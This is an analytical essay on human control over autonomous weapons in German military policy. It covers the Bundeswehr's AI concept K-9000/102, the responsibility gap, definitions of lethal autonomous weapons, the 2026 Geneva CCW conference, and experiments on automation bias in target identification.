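The older law on mines suggests a solution. Sauer cites the ban on unanchored sea mines in the early twentieth century and the ban on cluster munitions a century later as evidence that the wish to keep weapons under human control is not new. The Hague Convention of 1907 left sea mines legal in general but prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. An anchored mine stays where someone decided to put it, but a drifting one can reach ships that nobody meant to target. Cluster munitions also remain dangerous after the decision to use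 them, because some of the small bombs they scatter fail to explode at first and kill people long after the reason for the attack has gone.

A person can thus decide on an attack in advance, but only for the place, period and kind of target they considered.

### Machines that obey better than soldiers

The least disputed part of the argument is that machines cannot answer for what they do, and even supporters of military AI insist on this. In *Verantwortung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, his conclusion to the foundation's volume, Koch writes that machines always remain a "something" for a "someone", objects and never subjects. Benedikt Bussmann, a former officer and lecturer in military ethics who now works for the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, told the Austrian magazine trend that AI has no conscience and is only a chain of calculations. It registers pixels, features and probabilities where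 a soldier would see a human being.

Answering for an act involves more than giving reasons for it. A person can also hear objections, accept blame, suffer punishment and live with what happened. Engineers can correct or withdraw a program, but they cannot hold it accountable. Bodemann and Popp, drawing on the engineer Ralf Otte, do not expect self-aware machines in this century. Forecasts that far ahead are unreliable, but the argument requires only that the systems armies can buy now are not self-aware.

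Critics can grant all this and still object. Frightened, exhausted or vengeful soldiers commit crimes, and a machine feels neither fear nor hatred. If machines broke the law less often, insisting on a human decision would lead to more innocent deaths. Bussmann accepts part of this argument. He sees massacres such as My Lai, where American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers in 1968, as human phenomena that strict rules could prevent an AI from repeating. Bodemann and Popp also think AI might make the use of force more humane, provided the forces keep checking whether the gain is real. Grübel and Müller, in *Verantwortungsvoller Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, suggest that suitable technology might have prevented the German order to bomb fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2009 (they give the year as 2010).

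These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. At Kunduz, a German colonel called in an American airstrike on two tanker trucks that insurgents had seized, and it killed many civilians. Better sensors and analysis might have shown him who was standing around the trucks. That is a good reason to give commanders decision support, but even with it the colonel would still have made the decision himself.

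The My Lai massacre is partly an argument against replacing soldiers with machines. Bussmann is right that a program would not have run amok. But the soldiers there were also following orders, and a program would reject a criminal order only if the people who wrote its rules had wanted it to. During the massacre an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and got the villagers out, and an army of machines would have nobody like him. Innere Führung grew out of crimes that a government commanded and an army carried out, and a perfectly obedient weapon would not protect against crimes of that kind.

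It is also unclear how the number of attacks would change. Bussmann observes that people are less inhibited about killing as the act becomes more abstract. They must overcome more inhibition to kill someone with a hammer than to shoot from 500 metres. He wants more psychological research on whether AI continues this pattern. If it does, forces might commit fewer crimes per attack but still do more harm because they attack more often. None of these authors gives figures comparing the conduct of machines and soldiers in combat, so they have not shown that machines would do better.

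Even a proven advantage would not refute the argument. Dederer reports in *Letale Autonome Waffensysteme (LAWS)*, a 2018 survey of the law, that most lawyers do not regard lethal autonomous weapons as unlawful in themselves, and that some see compliance with the law of war mainly as a technical problem that engineers can in principle overcome. If engineers do overcome it, an army could use the machine to restrain people without letting it attack by itself. Ansgar Rieks, a former deputy chief of the German air force who gave the interview together with Koch, points to the truck in the 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market, which stopped automatically after the collision although the driver wanted to go on. A weapon that blocked strikes on hospitals would work in much the same way, and a person would still have to decide on every strike it carried out.

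### How much a person has to foresee

For Sauer, human control means that a person can foresee a weapon's effects and manage them at any time, and that the effects can be traced to that person. He stresses that this does not mean steering the weapon by remote control. Högl and Jüngst base a similar demand on conscience and apply it to software that only provides information. Their example is Prometheus KI, a warning system that the Bundeswehr has been trying out since 2021 and that reduces more than 10,000 messages a day to about fifty. They argue that soldiers who do not understand even roughly which sources it evaluates, and by what criteria, cannot in good conscience base a decision on its picture of the situation.

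The principle is hard to reject, because someone who approves an attack without being able to know what it will involve has approved it only formally. But nobody foresees everything about an attack, and supporters of the principle rarely specify how much foresight is enough.

Koch and Sauer both discuss a frigate that defends itself automatically against incoming missiles. In Koch's example, the missiles skim the sea, and the crew sees them so late that the ship's system has to assess the threat and assign weapons without waiting for a person. Koch notes that the commander switches this mode on deliberately and would not do so when sailing into Kiel during Kieler Woche, a large maritime festival. The example supports a broader conclusion than he draws. On the high seas, the commander can foresee that whatever flies in fast and low is a missile. The weapon and its settings are the same off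 Kiel, but with yachts, ferries and aircraft nearby, the commander cannot foresee what the system might hit. The combination of a narrow kind of target, an almost empty area and a short time makes the automatic mode acceptable.

Even defensive systems can be unsafe without human supervision. Sauer names the Patriot air-defence missile, which the Bundeswehr uses, as an existing weapon with autonomous functions. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Friendly aircraft were in the same airspace, and the operators did not foresee how the system would classify them.

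Loitering munitions in a city are at the other end of the range. Sauer argues that ethics and law require a human to select and engage the target here. Grübel and Müller are less sure about this type of weapon. They note that people set the area and the target beforehand, watch the attack on a display and can intervene, which favours calling the control sufficient, but that the munition identifies the target and attacks by itself. They leave open whether a person must be able to break off an attack that has begun, or whether parameters set in advance are enough. The frigate example suggests that preset parameters are enough where only the intended targets are likely to fit them, which is seldom true of a street with people in it.

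Koch's own position contains a difficulty. He compares the user of an AI system with a hunter who cannot know what goes on inside his dog but has trained it, knows it well and can use it properly. He also cites the program that beat a Go master with a move nobody expected. He says it would have lost if rules had confined it to familiar play, and that with swarms of drones "you have to let the AI off the leash". Rieks objects that aviation authorities do not certify systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. He would let the AI work within set limits and stop it wherever it does something it should not.

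Both men can be right if only the means are surprising. A hunter does not need to foresee the dog's path through the undergrowth, but has to know that it will go after ducks and leave children alone. Similarly, a commander can accept an unexpected route or formation from a swarm, as long as he or she knows what it will attack and where. The comparison with Go is limited because the program's surprising move was still a legal one on a board of fixed size, while on a battlefield somebody first has to set the rules and boundaries.

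### The responsibility gap

If no person could have foreseen what a weapon did, perhaps nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm. Sauer reports that many experts in international law consider this alleged responsibility gap possible when weapons with autonomous functions cause civilians unjustified and illegal suffering.

The munition that lost track of the marked howitzer and attacked another vehicle two kilometres away shows how the gap could arise. The operator aimed at a lawful target, and the officer relied on the weapon having been approved. The testers had examined it under other conditions, and the programmers had delivered what the contract specified. Each of these people has some excuse. The munition made the fatal selection, but it cannot be held responsible.

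The usual German reply is that responsibility is indivisible. *trend* asked Bussmann about an attack in Zaporizhzhia in which, according to the magazine, a Russian drone with on-board AI killed three people. He answered that a person decided to use the AI system and is responsible for the whole process. He would blame above all those who sent the system out knowing they could not fully control it. But he also advises against looking for one responsible person and wants to determine what each office involved was responsible for. Koch likewise assigns responsibility to those who use, build and design the system.

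There is some tension between these statements, and it helps to separate accountability from blame. An army can lay down in advance who must account for an attack, investigate it and bear the consequences in the service. If it gives this duty to the commander who deployed the weapon, somebody always has to answer. But that commander may not deserve blame. An officer who had no way of knowing about the munition's hidden search setting would be a scapegoat if blamed, even under a rule that named the officer in advance.

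Bussmann's remark about knowing the limits of one's control closes much of the remaining gap in responsibility. A commander who understood what the munition would do is responsible for the attack, and one who launched it near civilians knowing that its behaviour was unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk. If the forces had assured the commander that the weapon could not search again, the fault lies with those who tested it badly or concealed the results. Grübel and Müller extend responsibility to members of parliament and ministers, who are answerable for the equipment they choose and for what they fail to buy.

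As with any weapon, some harm will remain that no reasonable person could have prevented. Rieks describes how civil aviation handles such cases by demanding extremely reliable parts and leaving the rest to insurance. Insurance provides valuable compensation to victims, but it does not establish whether anyone did wrong, which is what concerns the doctrine of the citizen in uniform.

The gap opens when an army gives someone the authority to release a weapon but not the knowledge needed to judge it, so autonomy does not make the gap unavoidable. It may still be wide in practice, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people, some of whom work for a manufacturer that has its own reasons not to share it.

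### Koch's counter-argument

In the interview, Koch uses the appeal to responsibility to argue for superior technology, saying that without it "you forgo the ability to act in an ethically responsible way". He reasons that nobody can be responsible for a situation without being able to perceive it, decide and act in time, and that modern battle is too fast and complicated for unaided human senses. On this view, a commander who refuses machine support is still formally in charge but can no longer make the decisions.

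Rieks applies this to the demand for a human in the loop. He thinks AI is what allows people to stay in the loop, whereas others argue that armies must do without it because humans cannot keep pace. With a ban, he would have fulfilled his responsibility completely and would "lose every conflict". Others in the foundation's volume see using AI as a duty. Bodemann and Popp call it grossly negligent for superiors, who owe their subordinates care, to ignore AI. Grübel and Müller think politicians are morally obliged to use its potential for protecting soldiers, and they criticise Germany's long hesitation over arming the Heron TP drone. In *Gedanken zum Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz beim militärischen Führen und Entscheiden*, the naval and staff officers Bock and Schmarsow expect AI support to make human decisions faster and better. More recently, Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues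 (2026) have argued in *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* that the Bundeswehr must actively use AI to deter, and that it has considerable gaps in its capabilities on the digital battlefield.

This is convincing against the view that an army can avoid moral blame by staying technically backward. A frigate's crew that refuses automatic defence may die without having exercised any judgment, and a state that cannot protect its citizens has also failed in a duty. The doctrine itself requires soldiers to be able to carry out their mission.

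But the argument does not support unrestricted use of autonomous weapons. Officers need technology that helps them see and decide, but this does not establish a need for technology that chooses targets for them. Koch also recognizes that superior technology is not enough for responsible action. In the summary of his chapter, he warns that Europeans must not betray their values in the way they defend them, and he wants engineers to build for responsible use from the start. He also admits that the war in Ukraine surprised him. He had long believed that modern algorithms would lift the fog of war and allow surgical precision, but he sees a battlefield there that is both transparent and lethal.

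Speed also creates risks. Sauer warns that opposing systems could react to each other faster than people can follow and escalate a crisis that nobody intended, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden crashes on financial markets. He argues that limits on autonomy would not put Germany at a military disadvantage, because it has no use for autonomous weapons against people and could operate all others under human control. That seems too optimistic, because where jamming cuts the link to every drone, a force that insists on human selection will sometimes be unable to attack a howitzer that an autonomous munition like the enemy's would have found, and the howitzer may then kill German soldiers. Koch is right that such restraint can do harm and that whoever demands it shares responsibility for that harm.

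### The version that survives

Requiring a person to release every shot is too strict, because it would forbid the frigate's automatic defence, where a human release would add delay and hardly any judgment. But it is not enough that someone switched the weapon on, since that standard would allow the drifting mine.

A conclusion between these two withstands the objections. Before an attack, someone who can answer for it must know enough about the weapon and the surroundings to foresee what kinds of things the weapon will attack, in what area and for how long, and who else it is likely to harm, and must judge this acceptable. If the situation could change enough to invalidate that judgment, someone must be able to stop the weapon, or it must stop by itself.

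The munition over the wood may therefore steer itself to the marked howitzer after jamming has cut the link, but it must break off if it loses the target or can no longer strike it without hitting people the operator did not expect. It may search for other howitzers only if those responsible have good reason to believe that nothing else in the wood resembles one and that no civilians will come near. In a town they will hardly ever have such reason, so a person must decide on each target.

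This version of the argument requires more than a human pressing a button. An officer who approves forty proposals in a few minutes without understanding how the software found them meets any requirement for human interaction, but has not judged the attacks. It also places duties on those who test weapons and train crews, since the officer at the front can foresee only what they have found out and passed on. Whether the ministry's criteria in K-9000/102 meet this standard is a separate question, because a concept can assign the final decision to a human without ensuring that the human can make it.

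## What the Bundeswehr means by human control

The German defence ministry (BMVg) sets out what it means by human control in K-9000/102, its concept for artificial intelligence. On 29 May 2026, seven weeks after the concept took effect, the public radio station Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported that the news service Security Table had obtained a ministry document on the subject. According to the report, weapons with autonomous functions had to remain under human control within a responsible chain of command, and people had to be able to set and validate the rules for using them. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (BMVg, 2026), the public version of the concept released in August, contains the same conditions. It largely but not completely matches the classified version, so the Bundeswehr may have further rules that outsiders cannot read.

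Most of the concept concerns data, procurement, training and office work, and the section on human control fills about one of its 54 pages. The ministry wrote the concept for planners and asks them to enable responsible use of AI without substantially restricting or delaying it. Section 10(4) of the Soldiers Act binds superiors to service regulations, but it is doubtful whether a planning concept counts as one. An officer in the field will probably encounter the conditions for human control only after someone has turned them into rules of engagement, operating instructions or technical limits.

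### Innere Führung in the ethics section

The ministry requires that AI be used in line with the values, norms and principles of Innere Führung. It states this in a single clause and does not explain which principles it means or how a planner could recognise a system that violates them. The ethics section mentions neither conscience nor a soldier's right to refuse an order.

The Bundeswehr takes its practical criteria from NATO's principles of responsible use, which the ministry lists as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, and the reduction of bias. NATO's own list also includes governability, which means that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The German summary reduces this to a passing mention of governance.

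The next sentences weaken the requirement. The ministry wants planners to consider that normative preferences change in crises and conflicts. It also wants them to keep reviewing ethical principles and adapt them if necessary, so that the forces can keep up with technology and face an enemy whose conduct is incompatible with German values. But in its regulation on Innere Führung, the ministry declares the core of the doctrine unalterable. The two statements are compatible if only the application changes, for example if a captain may switch on an automatic mode in war that the rules forbid in peacetime. However, people are most tempted to relax a principle in a crisis, and West German planners developed Innere Führung after an earlier German army had let its standards shift with its government. The concept does set an outer limit. Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, who heads the ministry's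 innovation and cyber department, names the free democratic basic order as the highest premise when officials weigh the risks of AI, and international law applies regardless of these preferences.

The ministry calls its general approach human-centred. People keep control of critical decisions, both in personnel management and on the battlefield, and AI supports them but does not make decisions autonomously. Responsibility for developing a system, for using it and for its results must be clear. If a company makes design decisions for the Bundeswehr, someone must validate the product against NATO's principles, so that responsibility remains clear from manufacturer to user.

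This is hard to reconcile with a later rule, in which the BMVg wants a designated responsible person "or system component" for every decision. The rule makes sense for tracing a fault to a sensor or a program. But if it is meant to assign responsibility, it contradicts Innere Führung and the concept's own annex, where the ministry insists that responsibility for decisions stays with people.

### Control without interaction

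Germany committed itself politically to human control in the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems, which the French presidency published on 11 February 2025. The ministry takes the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the declaration. Under this commitment, the Bundeswehr must develop, introduce and use AI so that people exercise this judgement and control over military force within a responsible chain of command. No court can enforce a political commitment, but the ministry makes it a duty for its own organisation in K-9000/102.

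The BMVg then distinguishes human control from human interaction. People take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon strictly requires them to. How much interaction is needed depends on the operation. Air combat and operations at sea, which the ministry describes as far from civilians and civilian infrastructure, may need less than operations in a city.

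The distinction fits the argument from conscience and helps the ministry with an apparent contradiction. In the same section, the ministry rules out AI as an autonomous decision-maker but allows weapons to attack without human interaction. If an officer has decided where, for how long and against what a munition may act, the ministry can say that the machine merely carries out this decision. That is convincing when only one vehicle in the area fits the officer's description, but less so when five do, because the software then determines which crew dies.

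### The conditions for control

Since interaction is not always necessary, human control depends mostly on the ministry's nine conditions. The ministry concedes that states have not yet agreed on how to put human control into practice, and presents the conditions as the German and French view. It introduces them with "among other things", so the list is open to additions.

| What people must do | When the condition binds |
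|---|---|
| Have appropriate training | Before the attack |
| Understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it | Before the attack; during it, they can use this knowledge only if they can still intervene |
| Be able to evaluate and monitor its reliability | Before the attack, and during it if they have contact with the weapon |
| Be able to set and validate the rules for its use | Before the attack |
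| Set a precise frame for the mission: aim, types of target, duration and area | They set it before the attack, and it limits the weapon during the attack |
| Ensure through testing and certification that it is reliable, safe and predictable, and protect it from unwanted access | Before the attack; the protection must also hold during it |
| Carry out a legal review of the weapon | Before the attack, usually years earlier |
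| Bear responsibility for the decision to use it, for its settings and for violations of the law of war | From the decision onwards, including after the attack |
| Use it only within a responsible chain of command | Throughout |

The ministry gives the most detail about testing. Qualified staff who were not directly involved in developing a system must validate it with data not used in its training and examine how it behaves when something goes wrong. High-risk systems must also pass "zero-failure tests", presumably sets of cases in which a single mistake means failure. After retraining, a system must be validated again.

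Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions separately obliges states to conduct a legal review to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Such a review suits a shell that stays the same for thirty years better than a weapon whose software changes, and the BMVg wants frequent updates for weapons in particular, even during missions. The ministry requires a new conformity check after substantial changes to an AI system but does not specify whether lawyers must then review the weapon again.

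During the attack, the mission frame is the most important condition, because it can still limit the weapon when nobody is watching. For the loitering munition over the wood, the officer might set the aim of destroying an artillery battery, allow attacks only on howitzers, and limit the search to twenty minutes and two square kilometres. The time limit keeps the munition from attacking after the officer's knowledge of the area is out of date, and the boundary keeps it away from the next village. The target type is the weakest part of the frame, because in practice the munition can attack anything its program labels a howitzer.

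Of the nine conditions, only monitoring requires anyone to watch the weapon, and only to check its reliability. An office that collected error rates from many missions could claim to have met this condition without following any single flight. None of the nine requires that a person be able to call the weapon back, or that the weapon break off an attack by itself when circumstances change. K-9000/102 therefore meets most of the standard from the argument from conscience, but falls short on stopping an attack. The ministry would close much of this gap if it applied NATO's principle of governability in full.

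### What the ministry counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The BMVg complains that the public often wrongly equates AI in the Bundeswehr with lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. In a footnote it gives a definition that it agreed with the Foreign Office. To count as a LAWS, a weapon must have all of these features:

- Its primary purpose is to use lethal force solely against persons. Weapons for destroying missiles, vehicles or buildings fall outside the definition, even if they kill the people inside.
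- It works without any human influence or control. If a person has set an area, a time limit or a type of target, there has been some human influence.
- It perceives its surroundings and its own internal state, assesses the situation and makes decisions. Many existing weapons do this in a simple form.
- It acts rationally. The ministry gives no test for this.
- It evaluates the results and learns from them. A weapon whose software engineers trained beforehand and then froze does not qualify.

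Suppose a drone searches for soldiers by their body heat within a square kilometre that a commander has marked on a map. It picks a soldier and kills him without anyone approving the strike. Although most people would call this drone a lethal autonomous weapon, the German definition excludes it, both because the commander chose the area and because the software does not learn.

The ministry's definition of LAWS requires learning, which excludes the Bundeswehr's own weapons almost automatically. To prevent undefined operating states, the ministry wants to separate machine learning from operation in principle, using release procedures and separate technical platforms. This is a sensible safety rule, but a weapon that complies with it does not learn from its own attacks and so cannot meet the definition.

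Others define the term by what the weapon does. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention, so its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This definition covers a munition that searches a wood for howitzers, and much of a frigate's automatic defence.

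Sauer had already rejected definitions like Germany's in his paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. He argued that regulators cannot work with criteria such as lethality or the ability to decide and learn, and that autonomy need not be confined to a single weapon. One drone may find a vehicle, a server may rank it and a second drone may strike it, even though none of the three does everything on the ministry's list. He expected that almost any weapon would eventually be able to select and engage targets at the press of a button, so he wanted rules about what people do rather than a ban on a category of machines.

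The narrow definition of LAWS is less harmful than it could be, because the ministry's conditions for control apply to weapons with autonomous functions in general. The drone that hunts soldiers still needs a tested system, a mission frame and a responsible commander. The definition matters mainly for what Germany promises never to use. The ministry means a weapon beyond all human influence, which hardly any army would have a reason to build, but a citizen who hears the government reject LAWS will probably think of the drone.

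### Control by design and control in use

Sauer asked for an official German guideline on autonomy in weapons because none existed, and K-9000/102 partly provides one. In *Politologe Sauer*, an interview with the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin, he divides control into two parts. Control by design means that engineers build the weapon so that people can foresee and influence its behaviour. Control in use means that the person using the weapon knows and understands the situation well enough to foresee and influence what it does. That person then also bears responsibility.

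The ministry's conditions match this quite closely. Testing, certification and protection from unwanted access are part of the design, and the mission frame and the understanding of the surroundings are part of the use. The main difference is that the ministry's list does not mention influence on a weapon already under way, which Sauer includes where necessary. He says the idea of meaningful human control has largely prevailed among German generals.

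### A frigate under missile attack

Sauer would let a frigate defend itself without manual intervention when nine fast missiles are coming at it, and the ministry's rules allow this. The ship's defence is not a LAWS because it fires at missiles, the captain has switched it on, and it does not learn from the engagement. The navy can also meet all the conditions before the first missile appears by training the crew, testing the system, and limiting the automatic mode to fast incoming objects within a certain distance and to the period of danger.

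However, the ministry is too quick to assume that air combat and operations at sea take place far from civilians. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew fired deliberately, having mistaken it for a fighter. Human interaction did not protect the passengers because the crew lacked accurate knowledge of who was in the airspace. German planners should reduce the required interaction at sea only where someone has checked that no civilians are present.

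### A loitering munition that loses its radio link

Jamming makes control in use much harder. Sauer told Industriemagazin that some loitering munitions have to fly the last hundred metres on their own because no radio link survives there. In his earlier paper, he had wanted people to be able to manage a weapon's effects at any time and the Bundeswehr to give up systems that could not ensure control during use. In the interview, he conceded that a purely normative view could lead to the conclusion that armies must never use such munitions, but he now considers this untenable. He argued that an army that has to destroy a target without them will fire artillery instead, and nobody can steer a shell during its flight of dozens of kilometres. He thinks loitering munitions should be compared with the force an army would otherwise use, which may be more dangerous to civilians.

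The comparison with an artillery shell works for a munition that continues towards the howitzer its operator has marked. Like a shell, it goes to a place that a person chose, and it is probably more accurate. But a munition that searches again can fly to something else, whereas a shell that misses still lands near its aiming point. The comparison also assumes that the army would have attacked anyway. If cheap munitions lead to attacks that no commander would have carried out with artillery, those attacks should be compared with not attacking.

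K-9000/102 permits the flight to the marked howitzer, provided the ministry's monitoring condition does not require continuous contact. It also does not forbid a new search. If the officer knowingly set howitzers as the target type and two square kilometres as the area, an attack on a second howitzer there stays within the mission frame, even though nobody had seen that howitzer before the launch.

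The case is different if the munition follows a search setting unknown to the crew and strikes a vehicle two kilometres away. The Bundeswehr would then have violated several conditions before the launch. The crew did not understand how the weapon worked, and the officer had not set a precise frame for what it would do after losing contact. If the tests failed to reveal the setting, they were inadequate too, since validation has to cover how the weapon behaves when something goes wrong. In a dispute about the responsibility gap, the conditions therefore help to locate the failure, but they do not settle who has to answer for it, because the ministry requires only that "people" bear responsibility for the weapon's use and for violations of the law of war.

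### A strike in a city

Infantry might want to use the same type of munition against enemy soldiers in a street where civilians still live. Sauer objects to leaving the choice of target to a machine here on ethical, legal and military grounds. His military objection is that machines cope badly with uncertainty in new and complex situations, so the infantry would have to worry about their own safety if the munition alone chose the target.

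The ministry is less definite. It states that less interaction may be needed at sea than in urban areas, but sets no minimum for urban areas. Its general rule is that people interact with the weapon whenever possible. In a city with good radio links, this leads to the right result, because a person can look at each target and the rule therefore requires it. If the enemy jams the links, interaction becomes impossible and the rule no longer requires it, although the civilians are in the same danger.

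The other rules do not clearly exclude such an attack. The weapon is not a LAWS, since a commander chose the street and the software does not learn. The nine conditions do not prevent the commander from entering people as a type of target. Sauer, by contrast, wants the Bundeswehr to renounce weapons that target only people. The civilians' main protection is the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish them from combatants, take feasible precautions and avoid disproportionate harm. A commander who sent a searching munition into an inhabited street would find it very hard to show that he had complied.

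"Context-appropriate" judgment in a city should therefore mean that a person selects each target, and the ministry could have written this down. Where heavy jamming made this impossible, troops would have to do without the munition. If they shelled the street instead, civilians might be worse off, so the rule would protect them only if commanders were equally strict about artillery.

### The promise that a human releases every weapon

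Sonnewald gives a simpler account in *KI und Krieg*, a report for the public television broadcaster ZDF from a defence technology day in the Bavarian town of Erding. She writes that the Bundeswehr still holds to the human-in-the-loop principle and that a person must authorise the use of a weapon. She does not quote an official for this, so the wording may be hers.

If "in the loop" means that a person must approve every shot, the claim contradicts K-9000/102, in which the ministry expressly allows weapons to be used without interaction. It would also be untrue of current practice, because German frigates and Patriot batteries already have automatic functions. If the phrase means only that a person must switch the system on, the claim agrees with the document, but few viewers will understand it that way. Industriemagazin quotes Sauer as calling the whole idea of a human in the loop too crude.

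The event in Erding showed how hard the promise would be to keep. The Bundeswehr's innovation centre and its partner presented a scenario in which armed drones attack and a network of sensors, drones and unmanned vehicles responds within a few seconds. Sauer told Sonnewald that if development continues unchecked, humans will at some point become the bottleneck, and he expects growing pressure to take them out of the decision chain. An official who keeps repeating the promise until that happens will have to withdraw it in public. It would be more honest to explain now that some weapons will fire without individual approval, and within what limits.

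### Germany at the Geneva review conference

In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for their seventh review conference. The convention dates from 1980 and restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States had been discussing autonomous weapons under it for more than ten years.

ZDFheute's *Verbot von Killerrobotern* reports that Germany went to Geneva in favour of a legally binding treaty, but that its delegation made clear during the conference that it would accept less so as not to obstruct a consensus. The Foreign Office told the technology news site heise online, in *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol, did not rule out supporting a different mandate, and considered the deadline at the end of 2028 important. Germany and France promote a two-tier approach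 that would ban fully autonomous weapons that are completely removed from human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

This ban does not mention persons or learning, so as written it is wider than the definition in K-9000/102. The difference is small in practice because weapons "completely" removed from human control are still very rare. The second tier matters more. Under it, the BMVg wants all parties to the convention to commit to certain parameters for human control.

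The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban, and a month earlier 163 states had called for a binding instrument in a UN General Assembly committee. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. The United States, Russia and Israel reject binding rules, and Britain and Belarus had reservations. The United States had asked for five more years, and Russia blocked the formal sessions by refusing to accept the agenda.

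Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Germany's flexibility is understandable, because under the consensus rule insisting on a treaty could not have produced one, and a failed conference would have left no mandate. But the rule will still apply in 2028, so the same governments can refuse again.

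States that want a ban could also negotiate outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The leading military powers might stay away, but Georgia Hinds, a legal expert at the Red Cross, told heise online that not every state has to join at the start, because disarmament treaties create norms and a stigma that also affect exports and industry. Germany has committed itself to negotiating within the convention, but its statements leave open what it would do if the convention failed.

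The experts' draft from September 2026 is weaker than the German conditions. According to heise online, it does not require traceability, predictability and reliability, as K-9000/102 does. The draft also leaves out AI that selects targets for people to attack, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. The nine German conditions do not cover such AI either, because they concern weapons with autonomous functions. If a program proposes a house as a target and an officer orders an ordinary guided bomb dropped on it, the conditions do not apply to the program. For such cases the ministry relies on its general rules for AI, and above all on staff who can check whether a proposal is plausible.

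## Human judgment when software proposes the target

Under K-9000/102, software may select, rank and describe targets as long as a person decides. The value of an officer's approval depends on whether the officer would have rejected the proposal if it had been wrong.

### What an approval requires

An officer can pass this test only under four conditions:

- Independent information: the officer knows something about the target that did not come through the same program, such as the raw video, a second sensor or a call to the patrol near the wood.
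- Time: the officer can look at this information and think about it before the decision is due.
- Competence to doubt: the officer knows what a howitzer looks like under a net and in which situations the program tends to make mistakes.
- Real freedom to say no: the officer can reject a proposal without harm to his or her career and without having to prove that the program is wrong.

A person judging a proposed target needs expertise, time, information and the freedom to reject it, and none of these can replace another. An artillery expert with an hour to spare cannot check the software's label if the screen shows nothing else. An officer with good video and plenty of time may still approve every target because the commander counts rejections as delays.

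### Experiments on aircraft identification

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People show it when they act on wrong advice or when they miss something because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran an early large experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, that was labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst. They could keep their answer or change it.

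The effect of AI advice depended on how much people already knew about AI. Participants with the least background changed their answers in an estimated 20 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. These differences are modest, and the rates measure reliance rather than error, because they include changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. They still suggest that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more.

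Participants who had failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice more than a quarter of the time, compared with 18 per cent of the time for those with a perfect score. In the harder rounds, which allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, the rate was about 3.5 percentage points higher. The design does not separate the effects of time and visibility.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice,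 the estimated error rate, adjusted for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

The cadets' result is encouraging for armies, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. In their model, neither knowledge of AI nor success in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets may differ from the civilians in other ways, such as motivation or how the academy selected them. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

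Kahn and colleagues probably greatly overstate how often people in the same experiment rejected good advice. They count this algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups, far more often than people accepted bad advice. But only about half of the recommendations were right, so participants would have had to reject nine out of ten correct ones. The number of rounds in the analysis suggests that the count includes those in which the AI merely confirmed a correct first answer.

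Algorithm aversion can nevertheless kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that simply encouraged officers to distrust software would therefore not protect civilians.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. The civilians hardly reacted to this. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. Such trust would be sensible in real service, but in the experiment a "tested" adviser was wrong as often as an untested one. The cadets were relying on an assurance they could not check, as a German officer relies on the offices that certify a weapon. If the assurance is false, good training may not protect the officer.

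### When the software answers first

In both aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer with a ranked list on the screen usually sees the software's proposal first, and so has no earlier answer to defend. The experiments may therefore understate how strongly a proposal influences a targeting decision.

*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants looked at scanning results for several people and had to say which of them was a terrorist. Practically nobody chose person C without advice. When participants heard that an AI had identified C, 35 per cent chose C, more than chose anyone else. They said they trusted the AI, and several wrote that it does not make mistakes. The participants were not soldiers and nothing depended on their answer, so the percentage is weak evidence of how people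 in a military headquarters would act. But they heard the AI's answer before forming their own, so they had no judgment of their own to overcome.

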